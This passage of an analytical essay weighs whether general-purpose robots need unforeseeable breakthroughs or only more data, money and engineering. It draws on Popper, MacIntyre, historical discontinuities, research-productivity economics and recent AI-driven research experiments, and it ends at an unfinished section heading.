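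Brooks described in 2025 roughly what people needed to build, a way to capture and store touch, and within 14 months several teams had built versions of it, largely from known techniques. By the definition used here, that is engineering rather than a breakthrough. The touch data still has gaps. The gloves used by Li and colleagues record only pressure straight into the skin and miss the sideways forces that warn of a slip. In *SoTa* (2026), touch improved success on familiar objects but made a robot worse at picking up unfamiliar cups, perhaps because it had trained with only one object per task. I think Brooks was right about the data of 2025 but too pessimistic about how hard it would be to collect better data. Nobody yet knows whether better touch data will bring robots to human-level work.

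### Memory and learning on the job

Jobs such as fitting a kitchen take hours, and the worker has to remember what is already done. According to a survey of humanoid robots by Understanding AI (2026), Physical Intelligence's latest model has a memory of up to 15 minutes. To do this, it has to compress what it has seen into text, because a robot's sensors can produce a terabyte of data a day. Figure's robot has unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in one four-minute run of 61 actions.

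Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, isn't worried, because he thinks robot companies should build skills that last five or ten minutes and leave long-range planning to companies that make general-purpose AI. Understanding AI doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly, because people often learn something during a small task that changes the whole plan. For example, a fitter who finds a crooked wall may have to rethink every cabinet. Even so, memory looks to me like an engineering problem. In late 2025 It Can Think described robot models as quite bad at tasks that needed even a very short memory, and written notes are a known method with plenty of room for improvement.

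Learning on the job is harder. It Can Think cites an example from the researcher Khurram Javed: every household has some dishes that can't go in the dishwasher, and these differ between homes and change over time. A robot can't learn which dishes those are from training beforehand. The best reply is that it doesn't need to know in advance, because its owner can show it or a remote operator can take over and record a few examples. Teaching by demonstration has also become much quicker. In August 2026 Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon announced one that needed only a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes.

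These announcements deal with cases where a person knows what to teach. A good worker also notices mistakes that nobody pointed out, remembers the lesson for months, and doesn't get worse at other things. Engineers could store some lessons as notes, like the list of dishes, but it is much less clear how they could store a better feel for a stiff drawer. Apart from touch, this seems to be the gap most likely to need a breakthrough.

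### Hands, motors and legs

More data can't make a robot's fingers more durable. Engineers developed grippers with two parallel fingers in the mid-1960s, and these are still the most common robot hands. Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry. A hand that closes ten times a minute during eight-hour shifts would close more than a million times in a year.

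One reply is that robots can often manage without fingers. Russ Tedrake of MIT has trained a robot to core and slice apples with two simple grippers, and Brooks himself expects many future "humanoids" to have grippers or suction cups. But these give up some of the generality that made humanoids attractive. Another reply is that newer hands are far more capable, as Figure's syringe demonstration suggests, though a demonstration is little evidence of how well they resist wear. After 60 years of attempts, I'm not sure that ordinary engineering will produce a durable hand. Engineers can easily write down what it must do, but they may need a material or a type of motor that nobody can describe yet.

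Overheating is a simpler problem. Understanding AI reports that a year or two ago the G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, could carry a light box for about five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60 minutes, so it could work at most 14% of the time. It now works for five to 15 minutes and rests for ten, so it can work 33% to 60% of the time. Unitree builds cheap robots, so better components may help further. Overheating looks like an engineering problem, and progress on it has been quick.

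Legged robots are dangerous mainly because they fall. Most humanoids have to balance actively, so they collapse if their motors stop. Brooks warns people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Small humanoids seem safe, but a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that its motors must put in eight times the energy to keep it balanced. If it falls, it releases 16 times the energy, because the mass also drops from twice the height.

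Builders have several ways to reduce the danger. Neo weighs only 66 pounds (30 kg) and has tendon drives that prevent sudden violent movements. Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids in enclosures and plans to have them slow down or stop when a person comes close. Other companies use wheels, which are cheaper and stay upright without power but can't climb stairs or help a roofer. Understanding AI expects companies to make legs safe eventually, but considers this an engineering problem that faster progress in AI won't necessarily solve. That seems right, although engineering can be slow. Some of Agility's robots began to fall when they crouched because a circuit board had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose.

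### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg describes a different sort of gap, in the amount of data. This "100,000-year data gap" is the time a person would need to get through a large model's training data. Goldberg estimates that all of YouTube amounts to about 35,000 years of video, too little to fill the gap, and thinks precise finger movements are extremely hard to recover from flat video. In an interview for The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that humanoids would not become surgeons or butlers in two, five or even ten years.

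Much depends on the rate of data collection. In August 2026, Figure's Index app was taking in 30 minutes of video every second, which is 43,200 hours, or about 4.9 years, of video every day.

- At that rate, 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years (100,000 / 4.9 = 20,400 days).
- At 100 times the rate, which Figure says it is on a path to reach, it would take about 200 days.

Index had about 44,000 weekly users at the time, so each uploaded roughly an hour a day on average. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would require 4.4 million people. Figure also filters the video and discards clips too similar to ones it already has. If it kept a quarter of what it received, the two times would rise to about 220 years and a little over two years.

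Money and labour could close the gap that Goldberg measures in reading time, perhaps within this decade. But reading time is a weak measure of what robots need.

The 100,000-year gap depends on how fast people read. If everyone read at half the speed, it would double to 200,000 years, even though a robot would have just as much to learn. Much of the text also teaches a language model about law, history or celebrities, which a robot doesn't need to know to stack plates. People learn physical work in less than 20 years, which suggests that 100,000 years is far more than necessary, at least for a learner as efficient as a person. Goldberg expects the figure to be too low, because physical work is more complex than text.

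Third, an hour of one kind of data can't always replace an hour of another, so total hours can't always predict whether a robot will succeed. Physical Intelligence took a year to collect about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first model. Index takes in that many hours of video in under six hours, but the video isn't equivalent to robot data. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a robot trained only on human recordings with touch never succeeded, because it could not carry out human movements directly. With robot data alone, it also failed every time on three of the tasks. With 1,000 human recordings added to the robot data, it succeeded 84% of the time on those three.

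### Engineering first

Goldberg proposes building useful robots first and collecting the data from them. He would rely on what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, in which engineers divide a problem into parts, such as locating an object and planning the arm's path, and test and fix each part separately. Learned models would do the rest. His examples are the robotaxi company Waymo and his own company, Ambi Robotics, which used this approach to move from sorting packages to stacking them.

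Customers pay for the data, but collecting it this way is slow. Ambi has gathered about 5.5 years of data per year. At that rate, one company would need about 18,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data. More companies and machines would shorten this, but they would have to cover many kinds of work.

This too is a way of spending labour, and as with any task-by-task approach, the cost grows with the number of tasks. About eight of the 22 jobs in the sample from Nilsson's list are manual, so the full list of more than 1,500 may include around 550 manual jobs. As an invented example, if each of these has 20 distinct tasks and each task costs $5 million to engineer, all 11,000 tasks would cost $55 billion. If the cost of a new task instead falls by 20% every time the number of finished tasks doubles, the total is only about $4 billion. Ambi's single move from sorting to stacking is too little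 evidence to tell which case is more realistic.

Goldberg is closer to the people who think money and labour are enough, because he doesn't claim that an unknown idea is missing, but he expects general robots to take much longer than they do. He may also have been too cautious about the near term. In the 2025 interview he said that no robot could change a light bulb. Nine months later he co-authored *T-Rex*, whose robot scored 35% at screwing one in, with credit for partial success.

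### The 2025 debate

Goldberg also moderated the debate that closed the ICRA robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. The participants published their arguments that August in *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025).

Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Animesh Garg argued for the motion. Rus said that equations from physics work in controlled settings but fail in kitchens and hospitals, where robots need experience. Her group at MIT records volunteers as they cook, including where they look and how hard their fingertips press. Tedrake reported that as his group added demonstrations of more tasks, robots began to recover from mistakes in ways programmers once had to write by hand. Garg argued that robotics had been split into separate communities, and that data gives them a common foundation. In his view, researchers have to find out what works before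 they can explain it.

Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued against. According to MIT CSAIL, Kaelbling warned that without mathematical models, people risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Billard said that real-world data is scarce while the variety of tasks is endless, so new information matters more than volume. Park objected to the energy and tedious human labour required, and added that a robot which handles more than 99 per cent of cases can still cause a disaster in the rest. He would build in known physics from the start, so the robot has less to learn from examples.

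Most of the live audience leaned towards "false", according to Wang, who attended and took that side too. But the debate is a poor guide to what the speakers believe. Grassmann (2025), in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, notes that each had to defend an assigned side before moving towards a personal view, and that all six respect hybrid approaches. The motion also leaves out the possibility that matters most here, which is that a robot might need more than data but nothing beyond known physics and engineering. Rus came closest to raising it, although she was on the side defending data. She said that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are not suitable for robots, and that robotics will need other kinds of model that learn from less data. If she is right, buying more data for today's models won't be enough.

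## The argument that breakthroughs cannot be foreseen

Brooks and Rus both described roughly what they thought robots lacked. Some people go further and argue that if robots need a breakthrough, nobody can know in advance what it will be, so nobody can plan to buy it. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the reasoning behind this in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957).

### Popper's argument

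Popper was attacking historicism, his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history by discovering its laws. Marx was a main target. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes five steps from Popper's preface, which come to this:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
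3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails.

Step 2 matters most. Popper briefly argued for it by saying that if knowledge grows, people can't already have the knowledge they will gain tomorrow. He admitted that this is not a logical proof, but said he had given one elsewhere. The conclusion of that proof, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Popper inferred from this that no society can predict what it will later know.

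Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. A professor might tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam includes any such questions. Likewise, Popper's reasoning doesn't show that any unknown discoveries lie ahead. The article accepts that they probably do, since the past is full of discoveries nobody anticipated, but that is evidence from history, not logic. This is a serious problem for anyone using Popper against robot companies, because those companies deny that they need a discovery.

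Popper limited the argument himself. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, quotes a passage from his preface in which he accepts predictions that certain developments will happen under certain conditions. He ruled out only predictions of developments that depend on the growth of knowledge. The claim that more money and labour would produce a robot capable of human-level work is a conditional prediction of the kind he accepted. If known methods are enough, his argument doesn't apply.

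Popper's distinction between laws and trends is more awkward for the companies. Laws hold universally, while trends can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. A scaling law, despite its name, is a trend in this sense. A curve fitted to the failures of laundry-folding robots describes what happened over the range tested. Researchers need some explanation of why the curve has that shape before they can trust it at a thousand times the data.

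### MacIntyre and the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981), and credited Popper with the idea. He argued that anyone who predicts an invention in detail has already made it. In his example, two people in the Stone Age are talking about the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe a rim, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel.

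MacIntyre was arguing mainly against managers. *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation* (Beadle and Moore, 2006) explains that he thought managers base their authority on a claim to control social outcomes, which would require law-like knowledge of human affairs that nobody can have. An executive who promises investors a general robot by 2030 may be making this kind of claim. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a course outline from Dallas Baptist University, adds that people can sometimes explain an innovation afterwards that they could not have predicted.

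The wheel story works only because the prediction is so detailed. Without inventing anything, the Stone Age speaker could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Mises Wire notes that people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. The Technium, a technology blog, suggests that people expect an invention when it resembles something they can already picture. Atomic power was hard to picture because it works through invisible forces. A general robot is easy to picture because everyone has watched a person work, but picturing it is little help in finding a missing method for building it.

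### A budget with a blank line

Suppose a company wants to build a general robot and lists what it has to buy, such as recordings, chips, robots and staff. If the robot also needs an idea that nobody has had yet, then:

total cost = cost of the listed items + cost of finding the idea + cost of putting it to use

The company can estimate the cost of the listed items fairly well, but not the cost of the rest. It could budget $5 billion for research, but that would pay for researchers' time, which may not produce the idea the company needs.

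The date has the same problem:

finish date = the later of (date the listed items are ready, date the idea is ready to use)

If the company finishes collecting data in 2030 but the idea it needs isn't ready until 2045, the robot arrives in 2045 at the earliest. Nobody could predict this delay from the trend in data collection up to 2030, however smooth it was. The company may also have collected the wrong data, because a new idea can change which data are useful. Brooks was partly warning about this in his argument about touch.

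### What exactly is unforeseeable

People who call a breakthrough unforeseeable could mean they cannot foresee its content, its date, its cost, or whether anyone needs it. Popper's argument applies very differently to these four claims.

| Unknown | Example in robotics | Does Popper's argument rule out foreseeing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | How a robot could keep improving on the job for months | Yes, in detail, though not in outline |
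| Date | Whether someone will find out how by 2035 | No |
| Cost | How much it will take to find the method and use it | No |
| Need | Whether known methods would do the job with more data | No |

A forecaster can say without contradiction that someone will probably solve a problem by 2035, even with no idea how. But without knowing what the solution involves, the forecaster can't divide the work into stages and add up the time for each, as a builder would. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how long similar problems took to solve.

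The cost of using a breakthrough is harder to estimate than its date, because it depends on what the breakthrough is. The missing advance might be a few lines of training code that anyone can copy, or a new type of motor that requires new factories.

The two sides disagree most about whether robots need a breakthrough. Popper's argument doesn't help settle this, because the answer depends on what known methods can do, and people can test that now. A single success with known methods would show that robots don't need a breakthrough, but it is much harder to show that they do, because after any failure there are other known methods, and combinations of them, still to try.

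The argument also counts against pessimists. Anyone who says general robots are at least 30 years away is predicting that nobody will make the necessary discovery sooner, although they don't know what it is. McDonough's example is a pessimist, Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about producing food.

### Rutherford and the Wright brothers

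In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He later said that he thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards, while crossing a street. If a neutron broke up an atom and released two more neutrons, each of those could break up another atom, and the process would sustain itself.

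Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Physicists were firing particles at atoms, and most of the particles missed, so on average they put in far more energy than they got out. More money for the same experiments would not have helped. Atomic power did need a new idea, but he was wrong to dismiss it for that reason.

Szilard's idea was not enough either, because he didn't know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin found in late 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, and a team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. Nobody could have drawn up a budget for the bomb in 1932, but once physicists knew what to build, money made a great difference. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*) and produced a working bomb within a few years.

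In the other famous case, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests, that people would not fly for fifty years, as he recalled in a 1908 speech. The two of them flew in December 1903. Wilbur probably knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, yet his estimate was too long by a factor of more than 20. In the winter after his prediction, the brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured wing shapes for themselves, which looks more like good engineering than a breakthrough. So even people who need no breakthrough can be badly wrong about when they will succeed.

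Both stories are weak evidence about how often experts are too pessimistic, because people retell them for their irony. We also know of Wilbur Wright's forecast only from his own recollection, after his success had made it a good story. Overly optimistic predictions are easy to find too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

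### How often technology jumps

A better test would count how often progress broke from its trend across many technologies. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, attempted this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

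They examined 38 trends, including the heights of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives:

- 20 of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more.
- There were 88 such jumps, and 39 of them were of at least 100 years.
- 63 separate events caused them.
- Ten of those events caused a jump of at least 100 years that was also clearly outside the earlier trend.

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so technology in general probably jumps less often. Even in this sample, trends averaged only about one large, clear jump per thousand years, partly because some of the records include long early periods with poor data. Large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of the progress measured.

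A jump isn't the same thing as a breakthrough, so this may favour people who extrapolate trends less than it seems to. Grace, who described the ten events, links two of them to new basic science. They are the atomic bomb and a material, found in 1987, that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 degrees above absolute zero. The accepted theory had seemed to rule out anything above about 30 degrees. Most of the rest look more like the results of scale or persistence. For example, as far as Grace could tell, the *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, was built because its engineer thought it was a good idea.

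A breakthrough can also happen without a jump in performance. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, did not put the error rate in its competition ten years ahead of trend, although only two years of earlier results were available for comparison. Chess programs had no such jump between 1984 and 2018. Perhaps new ideas arrive often enough in some fields to keep a trend smooth. If so, a forecaster could extrapolate the trend successfully without knowing any of the ideas.

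Some jumps are even predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it is travelling extremely fast. Grace points out that anyone who saw that rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds could have forecast a sudden jump in how fast weapons could be delivered between continents, which came in 1957.

Robots could show a similar jump. In the 20-step job, a robot whose success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99.74% goes from finishing 12% of its attempts to 95%. If many jobs are like this, steady progress on single steps could suddenly make robots useful in a lot of them. Observers would probably call it a breakthrough, even if engineers had only improved known methods.

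### How far the replies go

The most direct reply to Popper is that individually unpredictable events can still occur at a steady average rate. Insurers don't know which customers will die next year, but they know roughly how many will. MacIntyre accepted something similar, according to the Dallas Baptist University outline, which lists statistical regularities among the parts of human life he considered predictable.

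A general robot may, however, need one particular idea. Suppose roboticists produce two major ideas a year. If one in ten would fill the gap, the average wait is five years, but if only one in 200 would, it is 100 years. Historians could perhaps count the major ideas produced each year, but nobody can work out what share would fill a gap they don't yet understand.

There are also often several routes to a goal, and an idea is necessary only if every route requires it. For example, robots can have wheels instead of legs, and a wrist camera can partly replace touch. If there were five independent routes to a general robot, each with a 30% chance of success within a decade, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 83% (1 − 0.7^5). But real routes are rarely independent. If all five need a durable hand that nobody knows how to make, the chance that any of them succeeds is no higher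 than the chance that somebody makes that hand.

Finally, scaling has produced abilities that nobody planned, such as GPT-3's arithmetic and RT-2's recognition of Taylor Swift. Generalist's robot model GEN-1.5 also has an unplanned ability. These cases are the best reason to doubt confident claims that some ability needs a new idea, but they don't help much with planning, because a company can't choose which unplanned abilities scaling will produce. For example, GPT-3's unexpected ability to add is not a good reason to promise customers a robot that notices its own mistakes. There is also less reason to expect an ability to appear if the training data leave out something essential to it, as video leaves out touch.

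### The forum version

People in online forums often use an argument like Popper's against predictions that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon. One post lists six research problems that its writer considers unsolved: planning tasks made up of smaller tasks, learning continually, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalising to new situations, and reliability. The writer argues that general intelligence requires solving all six, and that it is pointless to guess whether this will take 30 years or 120 because progress in basic science is hard to predict. The writer also agrees with the physicist David Deutsch that extrapolating a trend without explaining it is like believing in magic.

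Yet the same writer thinks that general intelligence is very unlikely within five to ten years. It is hard to hold both views, because someone who has no idea when a problem will be solved can't be confident that it won't be solved this decade. The writer could reply that six solutions are much less likely than one. If each problem had an even chance of being solved within ten years, and they were independent, the chance of solving all six would be under 2% (0.5^6). But this calculation requires estimates that the writer says nobody can make. It also assumes that one advance wouldn't solve several of the problems, although a system that learned well from a few examples would probably keep learning on the job more easily.

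The list is useful because the writer named the gaps before anyone had filled them. Robots have since made progress on at least two. HumanEgo learned from human video, and newer models can learn a short task from one demonstration. Neither problem is fully solved, but the post's claim that language models had made no progress on any of the six is a poor guide to the progress of robots by 2026.

In another forum discussion, from around the start of 2025, one commenter objected that the missing parts might be ordinary ideas rather than breakthroughs, like running a language model in a loop so that it can act on its own output. AI systems that do much of the engineering at AI companies could then help find these parts quickly, the commenter argued. An opponent replied that faster engineering would at most double the pace of research, because progress depends mainly on computing for large experiments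 and on senior researchers' judgement about which ideas to try. The argument had moved from whether anyone can foresee a breakthrough to how much faster breakthroughs come when more work goes into finding them, which people can study by looking at past research.

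## The case that research spending can buy breakthroughs

People who think research spending can buy breakthroughs accept that nobody can name the next idea, but they expect useful ideas to arrive at a rate that rises with effort. On this view a company can budget for research as an oil company budgets for wells, if it knows roughly what share of attempts usually succeed:

cost per useful idea = cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

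If an attempt costs $1 million and one in 50 succeeds, a useful idea costs $50 million on average. But there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that 50 attempts would all fail. A company that wanted to be 95% sure of at least one success would need about 150 attempts, or $150 million. An investor can understand that budget, but it assumes the share of successes stays roughly the same. The share may fall as researchers use up the ideas that are easier to find.

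### The rising price of ideas

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for this effect across many industries, products and firms. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = number of researchers × productivity of each researcher

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling in the density of computer chips. The industry kept up this pace for decades, but doing so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's productivity must therefore have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. Over about 45 years, that means the labour needed for each doubling in chip density itself doubled roughly every 11 years. They report falling productivity everywhere they looked.

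The result is less discouraging than the paper's title suggests. Nobody in 1971 could have described how people would make the chips of 2015, yet the industry kept improving chips by steadily increasing its research effort. This is about the best evidence there is that spending can produce ideas nobody has had yet.

Moore's law is an imperfect precedent for robots. It is famous because it lasted, and people have mostly forgotten the trends that didn't. Chipmakers could also use any idea that raised density, whereas a robot company may need one that fills a particular gap.

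Rising prices would matter a great deal to such a company. In the 20-step job, a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time has to halve its failure rate a little over four times. Four halvings would cost four times as much as the first if the price stayed the same, but 15 times as much (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) if it doubled each time.

### A 9% yield in mathematics

AI can now make research attempts, and in mathematics these have become very cheap. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group counts as one problem solved or advanced, the model solved or advanced about 9% of the problems.

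Most of the math results OpenAI posted took a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Most took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

In an earlier release, in August, OpenAI said it had solved ten open problems with about $2,000 of computing, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is $200 per solution, but it leaves out any problems the model failed to solve. If failures cost as much as successes and the success rate was 9%, as in October, each solution would cost about $2,200. This is only a rough guess, because the two sets of problems were different. But even ten times that, $22,000, would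 be a very low price for a result that mathematicians had looked for and not found.

But the 9% success rate is an average over problems of very different difficulty. The model presumably solved the easier ones, so a second pass over the remaining 91% would probably succeed less often. A robot company that needs one particular idea can't assume a 9% chance of success, because its problem may be one the model can't solve. If the attempt fails, the company can try again when a better model comes out.

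Mathematicians had also done part of the work by stating the problems precisely. Roboticists can't yet do this for every gap. For example, "keep getting better at the job for months" is a goal that somebody would have to turn into a problem a model could attempt, with a test of whether it had succeeded.

### What drove the progress of language models

Robot companies often cite language models as proof that more data and computing will be enough. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, helped to establish that belief with research in 2020 on how language models improve with scale. Yet in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer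 than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high.

This weakens the case that quantity alone is enough. If better methods explain most of the recent progress in language models, a robot company that only bought more recordings would be neglecting the more important cause of that progress.

By Gwern's estimate, GPT-3 would have needed 2.2 million times as much computing to predict text as well as a person. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, better methods would make up a factor of 2.2 million in a little over eight years (6^8 is about 1.7 million), with no increase in computing. Real gains don't multiply so neatly, but no budget could have bought the same improvement with the methods of 2020.

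The same finding encourages people who think money can buy new ideas. Companies hired researchers, gave them computing for experiments, and got better methods year after year. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On this view, spending matters as much as ever, but some of it should shift from scaling up old methods to trying new ones.

It is less clear how strongly this supports the claim that spending can buy *breakthroughs*, because algorithmic progress includes a lot of ordinary engineering, such as tuning a training recipe. A field can improve sixfold a year through engineering and still be stuck on a problem that needs a new idea.

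### Can AI choose the experiments?

If AI could do research on its own methods, the number of attempts at a breakthrough would no longer depend on how many people a company can hire. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of this research, the choice of experiments. One AI model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, which stays the same throughout, writes and runs the code. There are eight tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

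Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score, though the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up.

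Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the models' work was. They had an AI model classify 540 submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined published parts, modified a part, or included a part that didn't exist in the literature. None of the submissions included a new part, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, which weakens this as evidence that AI can't produce breakthroughs. A 40-hour task with a clear score may not require any. The result does show that AI can already do a lot of the cheap, systematic searching that makes up most research.

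Two other results matter for robots. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who could see their scores. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, but it is in the expected direction. The best experts also began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, so that they could ignore small gains. One of the models, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment, which would be a problem in robotics, where identical attempts often turn out differently.

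Choosing what to work on is a separate skill, and AI seems to be worse at it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This test slightly penalises originality, since a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued would score badly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% expected for human researchers and 50% for random guessing.

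AI companies are using these systems heavily anyway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this has sped up the company's research. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined the question in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

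### Robot ideas have to be tried

A computer can check a proof line by line, and scoring in *TasteVal* usually took less than ten minutes. Ideas in robotics are slower to check because somebody has to set up the objects, run the robot, decide whether it succeeded and put everything back.

Small improvements take many trials to detect. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new method has raised a robot's success rate from 95% to 97%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, it needs about 1,500 attempts with each version. At two minutes an attempt, testing this one idea takes 100 hours of robot time. Spending more on robots can speed this up, since a hundred of them could finish the test in an hour.

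Durability is harder to improve quickly. A robot hand that works eight-hour shifts runs for about 2,000 hours a year. If engineers test it round the clock at normal speed, a year of wear takes almost three months. They can test 50 designs at once, but they still have to wait almost three months to use the results in the next design.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), including Goldberg, tried to automate the whole research cycle on real robots. People first helped AI coding agents build a safe workspace, a program that recognised success, and a routine for resetting the objects. Without further help, the agents then read papers, formed hypotheses, rewrote the training code, ran the robots and studied the failures. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4 mm holes, and cutting a zip tie.

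The agents reached a 99% success rate, but the robot was allowed eight retries. If the nine tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 40% of them would do as well (1 − 0.6^9 ≈ 99%). Retrying is a useful skill, and a worker who fumbles a pin also tries again, but a job paid by the hour leaves less time for retries. The resets also put the robot at the start of the hardest part, so the agents were improving only a few seconds of work.

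Going from one robot to eight sped up the research, cutting the time for the block task from about five hours to two. If that relationship held, getting results ten times faster than with one robot would take nearly 190 robots. AI use also grew faster than the number of robots, because the agents spent more time reading each other's work. Each robot also spent more of its time idle. This is Bloom's pattern on a small scale, with each further gain in speed requiring more resources than the last.

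*ENPIRE* is good evidence that AI can take over much of the engineering in robotics. But the agents tried methods that already existed, such as behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning, so it isn't yet evidence that AI can come up with ideas that roboticists don't already have.

### What simulation can replace

In *ENPIRE*, all three AI agents solved the block task in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot. Real friction and objects vary in ways the simulation left out. Goldberg's complaint that simulation is unreliable for handling objects still seems right for robots expected to go straight from practising in simulation to real work.

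Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, use simulation more cautiously, as a "roughly correct laboratory". An AI agent builds a simulated copy of the workspace from a photograph and invents tasks that expose its own weaknesses. It improves a library of robot skills, written as ordinary code, until it is ready for the real robot. After each real attempt:

1. The agent replays the attempt in simulation and corrects the simulator until it reproduces what happened.
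2. It writes down several possible explanations for what went wrong.
3. It programs a repair for each one and tests them all in simulation.
4. It chooses one repair, or none, for the next real attempt.

With ten minutes on the real robot per task and no human demonstrations, the system succeeded in 26 of 30 trials of towel folding, barcode scanning and plate handling. The best alternative succeeded in three. The simulated towel was crude, which makes the result more impressive. The agent needed the simulator only to separate promising repairs from hopeless ones.

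Better simulation may speed up robot research more than cleverer AI researchers would. Suppose physical trials take up half the time in a research project. If AI did all the other work instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast. If simulation also replaced nine in ten of the trials, the project would finish 20 times as fast.

However, a simulator includes only the physics people have built into it. If a simulated fingertip doesn't deform like a real one, an agent can't use it to discover how a fingertip should detect a slip. Simulation helps most with ideas about planning and control, and least with touch and wear, where some of the more serious gaps may be.

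Similar projects are appearing quickly. In March, *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) described an agent that ran experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, though much of its work was fixing technical problems. *SEAR* (2026) describes agents that write robot programs, control robots directly, or run training experiments on another robot model, and lists seven comparable systems released since mid-September. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents designed the robots, but people built and tested every physical one and judged from videos whether it worked.

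### If AI could do every remote job

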